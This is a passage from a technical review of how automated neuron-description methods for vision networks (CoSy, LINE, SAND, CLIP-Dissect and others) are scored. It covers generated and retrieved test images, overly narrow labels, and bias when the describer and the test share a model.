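### Telling a wrong label from a missing concept

A label that fails on a second collection may be wrong, or the collection may contain too little of the concept to test the label. It can be hard to tell which, as with neuron 257 in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. On Pascal, its label is "bus", with an IoU of 0.279, the highest of any label among the 69 neurons. On ADE20k, "bus" scores 0.0, and the chosen label is "tent", with 0.042.

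Of the 69 Pascal labels, 18 are "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 score 0.0 on ADE20k, probably because the two datasets use different names. ADE20k appears to call these objects "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". The zeros therefore don't show whether the neurons respond to these objects.

But the name doesn't explain why Network Dissection labeled neuron 257 "tent". The method gave two other neurons the label "autobus" on ADE20k, so it could have chosen that label for neuron 257 as well. The regions marked "autobus" must have overlapped with the neuron's active regions no better than those marked "tent" did.

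Rarity could be the reason. Network Dissection counts a neuron as active on the top 0.5% of positions in the dataset. If a concept covers a fraction f of the total image area, then even a neuron that responds to nothing else can't have an IoU above

f / 0.005

A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the area can therefore never reach the threshold of 0.04. The two neurons labelled "autobus" on ADE20k score 0.042 and 0.067 there, but 0.142 and 0.200 as "bus" on Pascal, as one would expect if buses take up less of the area in ADE20k. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether neuron 257 detects buses but was tested on too few of them.

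Someone with the activations could settle it in three steps.

1. **Count the concept images** in the second collection, under every name it might have. For a label fixed in advance, the formula of Yan and colleagues gives precision a margin of 0.43 with ten concept images, 0.19 with 50 and 0.04 with 1,000. With fewer than about 50, the honest result is that the collection can't test the label.
2. **Keep the activation cut-off from the first collection.** A cut-off such as "the top 0.5%" always makes something active, even if the second collection contains nothing that the neuron responds to. The label then has a recall of zero on images that hardly activate the neuron at all. With the original cut-off, no image would count as active, and recall would be undefined instead of zero.
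3. **Compare the activations on concept images in the two collections.** If ADE20k's buses activate neuron 257 as strongly as Pascal's do, "bus" holds up, and "tent" only describes weaker responses. If they leave it inactive, the neuron responds to something that Pascal's buses have and ADE20k's lack, such as a close-up view.

The third step can also show that a label is right but incomplete. If buses activate the neuron in both collections and tents in ADE20k activate it just as strongly, the neuron responds to both. The label may leave out tents because Pascal had none.

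In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out that methods like Network Dissection may ignore concepts that are present in the images but that nobody has labelled. They instead use a segmentation model that can mark the regions of any concept a user names. They tested it on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18, with labels that could combine up to three concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog". For the strongest range of activations, labels built on the segmentation model's regions had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for labels built on human annotations. For the weakest range, the figures were 0.212 and 0.219.

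An evaluator could use such a model to find the unlabelled buses in a second collection. The evaluator needs to choose the list of concepts with some care, because the model labels each position in an image with the most likely concept on the list. If the list contains "bus" but not "lorry", the model may well label lorries as buses, and a bus neuron that correctly doesn't respond to lorries would appear to fail.

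## Scoring descriptions on images generated or retrieved from them

A collection of photographs with hardly any buses can't test the description "bus". An evaluator can avoid this problem by obtaining images that match the description, either from an image generator or by searching a large collection, and checking whether they activate the neuron.

Testing a neuron's description on images generated from it can catch errors that aren't apparent from the neuron's top images. For example, a neuron that fires on grass only near animals might be described as "grass". Given that prompt, an image generator will mostly draw lawns and meadows without animals. These don't activate the neuron, so the description fails.

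Generated images are also new, so the description can't have fitted them by luck. A describer that generates images, like that of Bai and colleagues, must generate a new batch for the test. The test's main limit is that it doesn't show what else activates the neuron.

### CoSy, step by step

*CoSy*, short for "concept synthesis", turned this idea into a standard procedure for comparing describers. For one neuron and one description, it has three steps:

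1. Put the description into a prompt and have a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, draw 50 pictures.
2. Run these pictures and a set of control images through the network, and record the neuron's average activation on each. The controls are real photographs of many different things, usually the validation images of the dataset that the network learned from.
3. Compare the two lists of activations.

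The comparison uses two scores. For n control images and m generated pictures, they are

AUC = (number of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more) / (n · m)

MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on controls) / (standard deviation on controls)

AUC depends only on the order of the activations. MAD, the mean activation difference, also reflects their size and has no upper limit. If a neuron's activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the controls, and a mean of 3 on the generated pictures, the MAD is 4.

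This AUC formula gives no credit for a tie, while the usual definition gives half a point. The difference matters for neurons whose activation is exactly 0 on many images. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all images, an unrelated description scores 0.375 instead of 0.5.

The team tried five prompts and two generators on 50 ImageNet classes, and used CLIP to compare the generated images with real photographs of the same classes. Images from the prompt "Realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the concept, were most similar to the real photographs, with an average similarity of 0.72. "A painting of" scored lowest, at 0.64. For scenes from Places365, "photo of" worked best. But the close-up prompt also produced the least varied images on ImageNet, where two images of the same class had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for "photo of".

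For the main benchmark, the describers produced their labels from 50,000 training images, and the controls came from the validation set, so the describers could not have fitted the labels to either group of test images. One illustrated example in the paper is less strict, since CLIP-Dissect's label came from the same validation images that served as controls. This probably made little difference, because the label depends on few of those images.

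### Correct labels against random ones

The team first checked the procedure on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers, using either the correct class name or a random one.

| Network | AUC, correct | AUC, random | MAD, correct | MAD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
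| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Both scores clearly separate the two kinds of label, but the test is easy because a random class name is usually very different from the correct one, as with "submarine" for a coffee-mug neuron. The experiment doesn't test the harder question of whether "coffee mug" would score higher than "cup" or "kitchenware".

The controls included real photographs of the correct class. These make up only one in 1,000 ImageNet images, so they can lower the AUC by at most 0.001. When the team removed them, the scores for correct labels stayed the same to two decimals, and random labels scored between 0.49 and 0.52. DenseNet-161's random-label score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, which is far too much to come from removing 0.1% of the controls. The rise probably reflects a new draw of random labels, since an average over 50 neurons has a standard error of about 0.03.

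Regenerating the pictures with different random seeds also made little difference. Across six classes and ten seeds, the average AUC was 0.998, and the lowest class average was 0.992, for "beer bottle". These labels were all correct, though, so the AUC had little room to vary. For a description with a true AUC of 0.7, using only 50 pictures can give a standard error as high as 0.065.

### What CoSy found for three describers

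The main benchmark used 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
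| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT's lead over CLIP-Dissect is too small to mean much on most of these networks. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the difference is 0.01 and each average has a standard error of about 0.01. INVERT also picks its labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage when descriptions are scored by AUC. CLIP-Dissect is ahead of INVERT on MAD for all four convolutional networks.

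INVERT and CLIP-Dissect differ most clearly on DINO, a vision transformer trained without class labels. INVERT can only choose from the dataset's labels, while CLIP-Dissect could also choose from 20,000 English words. Perhaps the labels fit fewer neurons in a model that wasn't trained to separate ImageNet's classes.

MILAN did badly everywhere. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, images matching its descriptions activated the neurons slightly less than ordinary photographs did. However, in the study by Bai and colleagues, people had rated MILAN's labels only about half a point below CLIP-Dissect's on the same network. A vague description can fit a neuron's top images reasonably well and still be useless for finding new images that activate it.

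The team also tested FALCON, on 50 neurons from each of several layers of ResNet-18. FALCON's usual filter would have left only 7, 5 and 15 neurons in layers 2, 3 and 4, so the team turned it off. FALCON's AUC was then about 0.5, no better than chance. This test is harsh because it includes neurons that FALCON would normally skip, but FALCON also scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on the 27 that passed the filter. All the describers did worse in earlier layers.

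CLIP-Dissect's AUC of 0.95 on ResNet-50 and its correlation of 0.19 on held-out photographs for that network's second-to-last layer can both be right, as in the earlier example of a neuron that detects one rare class. Pictures that match a neuron's label nearly always activate it more than an ordinary photograph does, but the label explains little of the variation among ordinary photographs.

Generating pictures is slow, which helps explain the small number of neurons tested. Generating 50 pictures for each of three descriptions took about 12 minutes on three graphics processors. At that speed, scoring three describers on 50 neurons takes ten hours per network, and scoring one describer on all 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last hidden layer would take nearly six days.

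### Counting pictures in the top 0.1%

SAND is a describer that uses masks to highlight the part of an image where the neuron responds. Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (*SAND*, 2025) evaluated it by generating pictures from each description and counting how many activated the neuron strongly. In the stricter of two versions of this score, a picture counts only if its activation is high enough to rank in the top 0.1% of the neuron's inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues classify this score as precision.

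Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the pictures from ten prompts chosen by eye for quality and variety. For ResNet-50 neurons, the table gives the average share of pictures that passed the stricter cut-off.

| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 23.9% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 8.2% | 22.8% | 38.1% |

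SAND's lead in layer 4 is well beyond the margin of error, while its lead over CLIP-Dissect in layer 2 is not.

Random photographs would score about 0.1%, so even MILAN's 8.2% in layer 4 is far above chance. In CoSy's benchmark, however, MILAN did no better than chance on the last hidden layer of the same network. One possible explanation is that a few of MILAN's labels are very good and the rest are useless. If 8% of labels were perfect and the others no better than random, the share in the top 0.1% would be about 8%, but the average AUC would be only 0.54.

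Generated pictures may also sometimes produce extreme activations regardless of what they show. The layer 1 scores suggest this, because all four describers did better there than in layers 2 and 3, although early neurons are usually harder to describe. Early neurons often respond to colour and contrast, and generated pictures may be unusually strong in both. The comparison did not include random descriptions, which would have shown how much of the score comes from the pictures' style.

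The strict cut-off also lowers the scores of broad descriptions, even correct ones. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs, which make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Only about one dog picture in 118 can be in the top 0.1%, so the correct description "dog" scores under 1%. With a cut-off at the top 1%, it would score about 8%. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron responds to something common.

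### Predicting what a neuron will do

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding the images that most activate a neuron and for generating and editing new ones. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response. The original and edited pictures give stronger evidence than two unrelated pictures would, because they have nearly the same face and style.

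MAIA's descriptions of real neurons predicted the neurons' behaviour on unseen data better than those of baseline methods, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*. Oikarinen and colleagues class this test as closely related to mean activation difference with generated images, so a description scores well if pictures of the concept activate the neuron more, on average, than pictures without it.

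A plain difference between average activations depends on the neuron's scale. It can fairly compare two descriptions of one neuron, but neurons with large activations count the most when the differences are averaged over many neurons. CoSy avoids this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations on the control images.

### Modelled neurons from a monkey's brain

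The highest success rates for a reversed test come from neuroscience. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in areas V1 and V4 of the macaque visual cortex. V1 handles simple features such as edges, while V4 responds to more complex combinations of shape, colour and texture.

No monkey saw the generated images. All the responses came from "digital twins", networks trained to predict how a recorded neuron responds to an image. For V4, each modelled neuron is a weighted sum of features from a ResNet-50, so it also counts as a unit of a vision network. The procedure for each neuron was as follows:

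1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet images through the digital twin and take the 15 with the highest predicted response.
2. Have the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro write a description from detailed captions of those 15 images.
3. Have Gemini turn the description into 15 varied prompts, and have the generator Imagen 4.0 draw them.
4. Rotate, shift and resize each picture slightly differently many times, and keep the version with the highest predicted response.
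5. Find where that response falls among the responses to the 1.2 million images.

The fourth step is included because a text-to-image model can't draw an edge at exactly the angle a neuron prefers. The team applied the same changes to random images for comparison. The first two columns of numbers below are the published results for 205 V4 neurons. The last column shows how often we would expect the best of 15 random photographs to pass without rotating or resizing, which is calculated rather than measured.

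| Response above | Pictures from descriptions | Random images | Best of 15 random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 99.5% | 33.2% | 79% |
| 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% | 54% |
| 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% | 14% |

The published comparison of 96.1% with 8.8% (about 10% in the abstract) probably exaggerates the effect. The 96.1% is the share of neurons whose best picture passed the 95th percentile. A random photograph has a 5% chance of passing, so the best of 15 would pass for about 54% of neurons. The published 8.8% is too low to be a best-of-15 result. The gap at the 99th percentile is better evidence, because 84.4% of neurons passed and only about 14% would pass with the best of 15 random photographs. Rotating and resizing the random photographs would narrow that gap.

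The 95th percentile is also 50 times more lenient than SAND's cut-off. It includes 60,000 of the 1.2 million images, but the description came from only 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the same tail is a weaker result than matching the original images, and they didn't compare the two directly.

The sample may also favour neurons that are easy to describe. The team kept only neurons whose digital twin predicted real responses to new images with a correlation above 0.4, which was 84% of the recorded V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4. The team calls testing on living animals an essential next step.

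Unlike the other tests, this one also covered images that should suppress a neuron's response. For neurons with a high enough baseline, the team wrote a second description from the 15 images with the lowest responses. Images matching that description brought 97.6% of these V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, compared with 13.3% for random images. The effect was weaker in V1, at 56.6% compared with 23.5%, possibly because a single phrase may not cover all the kinds of image that fail to activate an edge detector.

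### Searching for real photographs

An evaluator can also search for photographs that match the description, which avoids the oddities of generated images. The photographs need to come from a collection that was not used to produce the description. CLIP or SigLIP ranks the collection by how well each image matches the text, and the evaluator compares the neuron's activations on the top 50 or so with its activations on random images from the same collection.

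No published benchmark seems to compare describers on retrieved photographs alone, so the evidence comes from smaller experiments. Bykov and colleagues' experiment with Chinese watermarks is close to such a test, but the label's score comes from the same pictures INVERT used to choose it, so the result isn't held-out.

Taking class photographs from a labelled dataset is another kind of retrieval. *CoSy* compared such photographs with generated pictures of the same class and found that both activated the class's output neuron to a similar degree. The two methods should therefore give similar scores when a description is also a class name, at least on output neurons. Retrieval is harder for free-form descriptions because no dataset has labels for all of them, which is the reason *CoSy* gives for generating pictures.

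The main weakness of retrieval is that some of the images won't show the concept. If a share q of them does, and the rest activate the neuron no more than random images do, the measured AUC is

q × (true AUC) + (1 − q) × 0.5

A perfect description scores 0.90 when 80% of the images show the concept. Scores are much lower for rare concepts. A concept that appears in one of every 1,000 images has 50 examples in a collection of 50,000. Suppose a model recognises 45 of them and wrongly accepts 1% of all other images. That adds about 500 wrong images, so only 8% of those retrieved show the concept, and the perfect description scores 0.54. Taking only the top-ranked images helps, but if the evaluator takes 100, at least half will be wrong and the score can't exceed 0.75.

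These errors can also raise the score of a wrong description. Suppose a neuron responds only to lorries and its description is "bus". If half of the retrieved images are lorries retrieved by mistake, the AUC is about 0.75 when it should be 0.5. Such mistakes are likely, because a search model tends to confuse things that look alike. Checking 50 images by hand would catch most of these mistakes.

Even if every retrieved image is correct, real photographs keep their usual surroundings. A search for "grass" also returns meadows with cows, which activate a neuron that responds only when grass and cows appear together. The evaluator would have to search for "empty meadow" as well, while a generator can draw grass in any setting.

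The other problem is that searching the original probe dataset for a CLIP-Dissect label would return many of the exemplars used to choose it, since CLIP matched the label to those images.

### Descriptions that are hard to draw

MILAN's descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". A text-to-image model can't reliably generate images of these, and *CoSy* gives this as a likely reason for MILAN's low scores. A description could therefore score low because the generated image is poor, even if the description is accurate.

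CoSy replies that a description should be understandable to people, so a failure on abstract phrases partly reflects the quality of the description. That is fair for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which tell a reader very little, but less fair for "white areas", because anyone can see whether an image contains them. A few lines of code could draw white shapes of various sizes without a text-to-image model.

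The V1 results show that generators can handle some simple features. Images generated from descriptions, which were mostly about edges, spatial detail and contrast, drove 80.6% of V1 neurons above the 99th percentile. But this required a full search over rotations. CoSy doesn't include such a search, so it may underrate correct descriptions of early neurons that respond to one angle.

It would help to check the pictures before running them through the network. If raters or a separate model can't recognise the described concept in them, the evaluator can report that the description wasn't testable instead of giving it an AUC near 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that the neuron doesn't respond to the concept.

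### Unnatural pictures

Generated pictures differ from photographs in ways unrelated to the description. They may have cleaner backgrounds, stronger colours or larger objects. If a neuron responds to one of these features, almost any description of the neuron would score well, because the controls are real photographs.

*CoSy* tested this on 50 classes in each of four classifiers. Generated pictures activated the correct output neuron slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. The close-up prompt could explain the difference, since an object that fills the frame raises the average over the activation map.

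That experiment covers only output neurons, but the benchmark is somewhat reassuring about hidden ones. MILAN's and CLIP-Dissect's pictures came from the same generator and prompt, yet on ResNet-50 MILAN scored 0.44 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95. The style of the pictures therefore can't have produced the high score, though it could still raise the scores of particular neurons.

A better control would be pictures generated from the descriptions of other neurons. Both groups would then have the same style and differ only in content. This would require no extra pictures, because a benchmark with 50 neurons already has pictures for the other 49.

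### Labels that are too specific

The most serious objection is that the test favours narrow descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that it labels only the generated images as showing the concept and all the controls as not showing it, even though some controls do show it. A score that penalised these missing labels would unfairly mark down correct descriptions. AUC and MAD are mostly unaffected by missing labels, which suits generated images but is also why both scores fail the missing-labels test.

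Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs, and most strongly to pugs. With ImageNet photographs as controls, the correct description "dog" has an AUC of about 0.94, because 11.8% of the controls are dogs too. The narrower description "pug" scores above 0.99, and the test doesn't show that the neuron also responds to every other breed.

Whether the test catches descriptions that are too broad depends on how varied the pictures are. A small experiment in *CoSy* suggests they may not be varied enough. It used generated pictures of "pug", "ladybug" and every broader category above them, up to "entity". Pictures from a broad prompt were about as similar to one another as pictures from a narrow one. If a generator mostly draws dogs when the prompt is "animal", a neuron that responds only to dogs will pass as an animal neuron. Varied prompts, like those that Gemini wrote for the macaque study, should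 reduce this risk.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a separate model judge whether each image, including the controls, contains the concept. The evaluator can then use a score that passes both label checks. For a neuron that responds equally to all dogs, "dog" would have a correlation of 1 over a collection like ImageNet, while "pug" would have a correlation of only about 0.09.

If an evaluator instead combines precision on generated images with recall on real ones, the result depends on which real images are used. For the neuron that responds most strongly to pugs, the ten real images with the highest activations may well all be pugs. If raters see only those, "pug" would get perfect recall as well as perfect precision. To show that the label is too narrow, the real images must also include some with weaker activations, where the other breeds appear.

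## When the describer and the test share a model

A description can have an unfair advantage on generated test pictures, even though they are new to the network, if the describer has already tried out candidates on pictures from the same generator. Suppose a neuron responds to water, and an image generator nearly always draws storks wading. A describer that uses this generator may settle on "stork" because its stork pictures activate the neuron strongly. Fifty new stork pictures from the same generator would seem to confirm the label, since they would show water too, but a photograph of a stork nesting on a chimney would not activate the neuron.

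The same problem arises when the describer and the test use the same model, or closely related models, to judge what an image shows.

### How LINE searches for a label

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, present a describer that never looks at a neuron's exemplars. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts, each with the neuron's average activation on generated pictures of that concept. The search has four steps:

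1. Run 50 photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. Put the five classes with the highest average activation on the scoreboard, along with five random ones, and score all ten again on generated pictures.
2. Show the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which proposes a new concept of one to three words.
3. Have Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draw five pictures of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
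4. Add the concept to the scoreboard with the neuron's average activation on the five pictures.

LINE repeats the last three steps ten times. The language model then sums up the three best concepts in one more candidate, and LINE returns whichever concept has the highest score.

For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the best starting concept was "pool table", which scored 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" and "barbell". In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later concept beat it. On average, the language model supplies the winning label for about a quarter of neurons, while the rest keep one of the starting concepts.

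### Why new pictures don't remove the advantage

Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated LINE on CoSy, which, like LINE, uses SDXL. CoSy generates 50 new images with a different prompt, so its test images are held out in the usual sense.

LINE shares CoSy's generator and, in effect, searches for the label that will do best on CoSy's test, with five pictures per label where CoSy uses 50. CoSy's MAD score, the mean activation difference, compares a neuron's activation on the generated pictures with its activation on controls. The controls are the same for every description of a given neuron, so the label with the highest average activation on SDXL's pictures also has the highest MAD.

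A candidate's score during the search has three parts: the neuron's response to the concept, the effect of how the generator draws it, and random variation between pictures. Suppose 20 candidates fit a neuron equally well. The generator's effect varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual pictures vary with a standard deviation of 1. With five pictures per candidate, the winner's score will be about 1.25 too high on average. On new pictures from the same generator, it will still be about 0.70 too high.

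Drawing more pictures during the search makes this worse. With 50 pictures per candidate, the winner's score is 0.97 too high, and 0.90 of that error remains on new pictures. The extra pictures average out the luck, so the generator's biases have more influence on which candidate wins.

### Replacing LINE's generator

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for INVERT, 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. Part of this lead may come from the word lists for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, because Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the dataset class names that the original CoSy benchmark had added. With those names included, and a different sample of neurons, the two methods had scored 0.95 and 0.96 on this network in CoSy.

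The team recognised that the shared generator might also help LINE, so they reran LINE with a different generator, FLUX.1 [dev], and kept SDXL for CoSy. The last column under each score shows the best result from the other three methods.

| Network | AUC: LINE, SDXL | AUC: LINE, FLUX | AUC: best other | MAD: LINE, SDXL | MAD: LINE, FLUX | MAD: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.76 | 4.45 | 3.42 |
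| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 3.77 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.56 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 3.69 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 1.12 |
| All six | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.74 |

Both scores fell on every network. LINE stayed ahead of the other methods except on the Places365 ResNet-18, where CLIP-Dissect now had the higher MAD.

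On real photographs, the two versions did about equally well. When SigLIP judged how well each photograph matched the label, the average correlation was 0.047 with SDXL and 0.046 with FLUX. Individual networks varied more, with the correlation falling from 0.081 to 0.065 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and rising from 0.057 to 0.066 on the ImageNet ResNet-18. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the choice of generator matters only when the test uses a matching one, and that LINE's lead doesn't depend on the match.

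That seems broadly right, but the shared model still accounts for about a fifth of LINE's overall lead in AUC and about a third of its lead in MAD. MAD is the better guide here, because AUC can't go above 1 and LINE's is already close to that. FLUX doesn't seem to be a worse generator for the search. On 100 neurons, FLUX's pictures of the best labels found with FLUX activated the neurons about as strongly as SDXL's pictures of the best labels found with SDXL (p = 0.80).

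The remaining lead may still be inflated, for two reasons. The FLUX version also picks the label with the highest average activation, so it still scores labels the way CoSy does. The two generators are also similar. Zaigrajew and colleagues observe that both tend to produce stylised pictures, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces more photographic ones. Both also encode their prompts partly with a text model from the CLIP family.

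Without its search loop, LINE returns the best of its ten starting concepts. Adding the loop raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the average MAD from 3.01 to 3.71, but raised the correlation on photographs only from 0.045 to 0.047. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the search score, which is closely related to AUC and MAD but only weakly related to correlation. When FLUX replaced SDXL in the loop, more than half of the gain in AUC and MAD remained. This suggests that much of the gain is stronger activation on generated pictures in general, and some of it is specific to SDXL.

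A fuller experiment would change the test's generator too. If A(g, h) is the average score of labels found with generator g on test pictures from generator h, the advantage of a match between SDXL (S) and FLUX (F) is

½ [A(S, S) − A(F, S) + A(F, F) − A(S, F)]

This cancels out any general difference between the two versions of LINE and any difference in how easy the two sets of test pictures are. Zaigrajew and colleagues report only the first two terms.

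A shared generator doesn't guarantee a high score. One neuron in the Places365 ResNet-18 had an average activation of 5.52 on LINE's pictures of "swim suit", about twice its 99th percentile on photographs. But on CoSy, the same label had an AUC of 0.42, which is below chance. CLIP-Dissect's "swimwear" scored 0.29 and INVERT's "swimsuit" scored 0.50. Since all three describers produced nearly the same label, the problem may be CoSy's pictures, perhaps because CoSy usually prompts for close-ups.

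### Describe-and-Dissect's selection step

Describe-and-Dissect also uses an image generator to choose its label, but it compares only five candidates. Bai and colleagues rank the candidates by how strongly their generated pictures activate the neuron and give them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from strongest to weakest. They then multiply each candidate's points by the CLIP similarity between its pictures and the exemplars.

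The candidate with the weakest activations therefore can't win. The second-ranked candidate beats the first only if its pictures' similarity to the exemplars is more than a third higher. Activation on Stable Diffusion's pictures largely decides the label, so a test that uses the same generator would favour that label.

The advantage should be smaller than LINE's, because the best of five candidates gains less from the generator's tendencies than the best of 20. In the hypothetical example above, with five pictures each, it would shrink by more than a third. Describe-and-Dissect didn't visibly benefit on CoSy, although SDXL is a later model in the Stable Diffusion series. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that its AUC was below CLIP-Dissect's on all four convolutional networks in their comparison. A bug in its cropping code affected the results on the two transformers. They blame the method's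 use of cropped images, which can lead to vague candidates. The selection step can't produce a good description if all five candidates are poor.

The describer and the test also both use CLIP in one of Bai and colleagues' evaluations, which compares labels for output neurons with the class names. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.76 and MILAN 0.71 on CLIP text similarity. The gap was wider with MPNet, a separate text model (0.46 and 0.28), so Describe-and-Dissect's lead can't be due to CLIP alone.

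### Describing and simulating with SigLIP

Oikarinen and Weng require one model to write the description and a different model to simulate the neuron from it. They argue that if the same model did both, a description could score well even if it used a concept the model misunderstands or was a code that no person could read. For example, a model that took "jaguar" to mean only the car might give that label to a neuron that responds to sports cars. The same model would then correctly predict high activations on sports cars, while a person who read the label might expect big cats. GPT-4 did both jobs in the earlier work on language models that inspired their test.

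Something similar seems to happen between CLIP and the image generator SDXL. For one neuron in the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE's two best concepts are "ptarmigan" (a kind of grouse) and "bird", and INVERT's label is "bird of prey". CLIP-Dissect calls the neuron "juvenile", which has an AUC of 0.95 on CoSy. Many readers would think of teenagers, but captions of wildlife photographs often use "juvenile" for a young bird, and CLIP and SDXL probably both learned this use from such captions.

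In Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng describe neurons with one SigLIP model and simulate them with a larger one. The larger model is a separate network, so it can correct some of the smaller one's mistakes. But the two share a training method and probably learned from much the same captions, so they are likely to share any odd uses of words in those captions. Oikarinen and Weng also calibrated both on the same ImageNet labels, which further limits their independence.

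The table shows how much of each describer's score remained when an original CLIP model replaced the simulator. The scores are average correlations in the last group of layers.

| Describer | Relies on | ResNet-50: SigLIP simulator | ResNet-50: CLIP simulator | Share kept, ResNet-50 | Share kept, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | neither | 0.124 | 0.100 | 81% | 80% |
| MILAN | neither | 0.092 | 0.079 | 86% | 82% |
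| Linear Explanations (labels) | neither | 0.292 | 0.255 | 87% | 83% |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP | 0.187 | 0.173 | 92% | 88% |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | 78% | 72% |

On both networks, the CLIP-based describer lost the least and the SigLIP-based one lost the most, as expected if each model family favours its own descriptions. The SigLIP version's lead over the labels version fell by half on ResNet-50, from 0.085 to 0.042, and by two thirds on ResNet-18.

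Part of the SigLIP version's loss could also come from the longer list it chooses from, which includes thousands of English nouns. The weaker CLIP simulator may not recognise some of them in pictures.

Oikarinen and Weng also tried CLIP as the describer with the SigLIP simulator, which gave a correlation of 0.324 on ResNet-50. They don't report a score for CLIP in both roles. If sharing a model gave no advantage, that score should be about 0.324 × 0.296 / 0.377, or 0.25. A much higher score would be direct evidence of an advantage. It would also show how large the advantage can get, because the describer and simulator would be exactly the same model.

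### What each remedy leaves untested

Testing with a different generator removes the effect of habits peculiar to one model. Ideally, the evaluator should choose it after the descriptions are fixed, because otherwise a describer like LINE could switch to the same generator. Habits that all generators share would remain. For example, if most photographs of storks show them near water, every generator may draw them there. Having people check the pictures wouldn't help, since the pictures do show storks. A new generator also doesn't fix labels that are too narrow.

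Natural images don't require a generator, but a person or model has to decide which photographs show the concept. If SigLIP is used for this, the test is less independent for describers built on SigLIP or CLIP. The test is a better check on LINE, which doesn't use either model to score its candidates.

But natural images can bring back the original problem of reuse. LINE's first step runs all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network, and the correlation test for ImageNet networks uses the same set. For a neuron unrelated to every class, the best of the 1,000 classes would reach a correlation of about 0.014 by chance. The effect on real neurons is probably smaller, but LINE's average correlation is only 0.047. The two Places365 networks avoid this overlap because their test photographs come from Places365.

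**Human labels** remove the judging model from the test and reflect what words mean to the people who will read the descriptions. But ImageNet has a label for "dumbbell" and none for "table-based exercise", so an evaluator would have to pay people to label images for many free-form descriptions.

Even human labels can be used both to choose a description and to test it. INVERT and the labels version of Linear Explanations choose their descriptions using dataset labels. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labeled only "sofa", the describer and the test both treat the dog as absent. Asking new raters to label the test images would remove this shared error.

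Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the object named in a neuron's label from photographs that activated the neuron. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding neuron's activation close to zero. This test would expose the false label "stork", because a water neuron would stay active after the stork was removed.

The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the picture, and a change in resolution could lower the activation by itself. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would be a useful control. Even a perfect edit shows only that the object matters in photographs that already activate the neuron, so the evaluator would still need other images to test whether the object activates it elsewhere.

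## How published methods score under a stricter test

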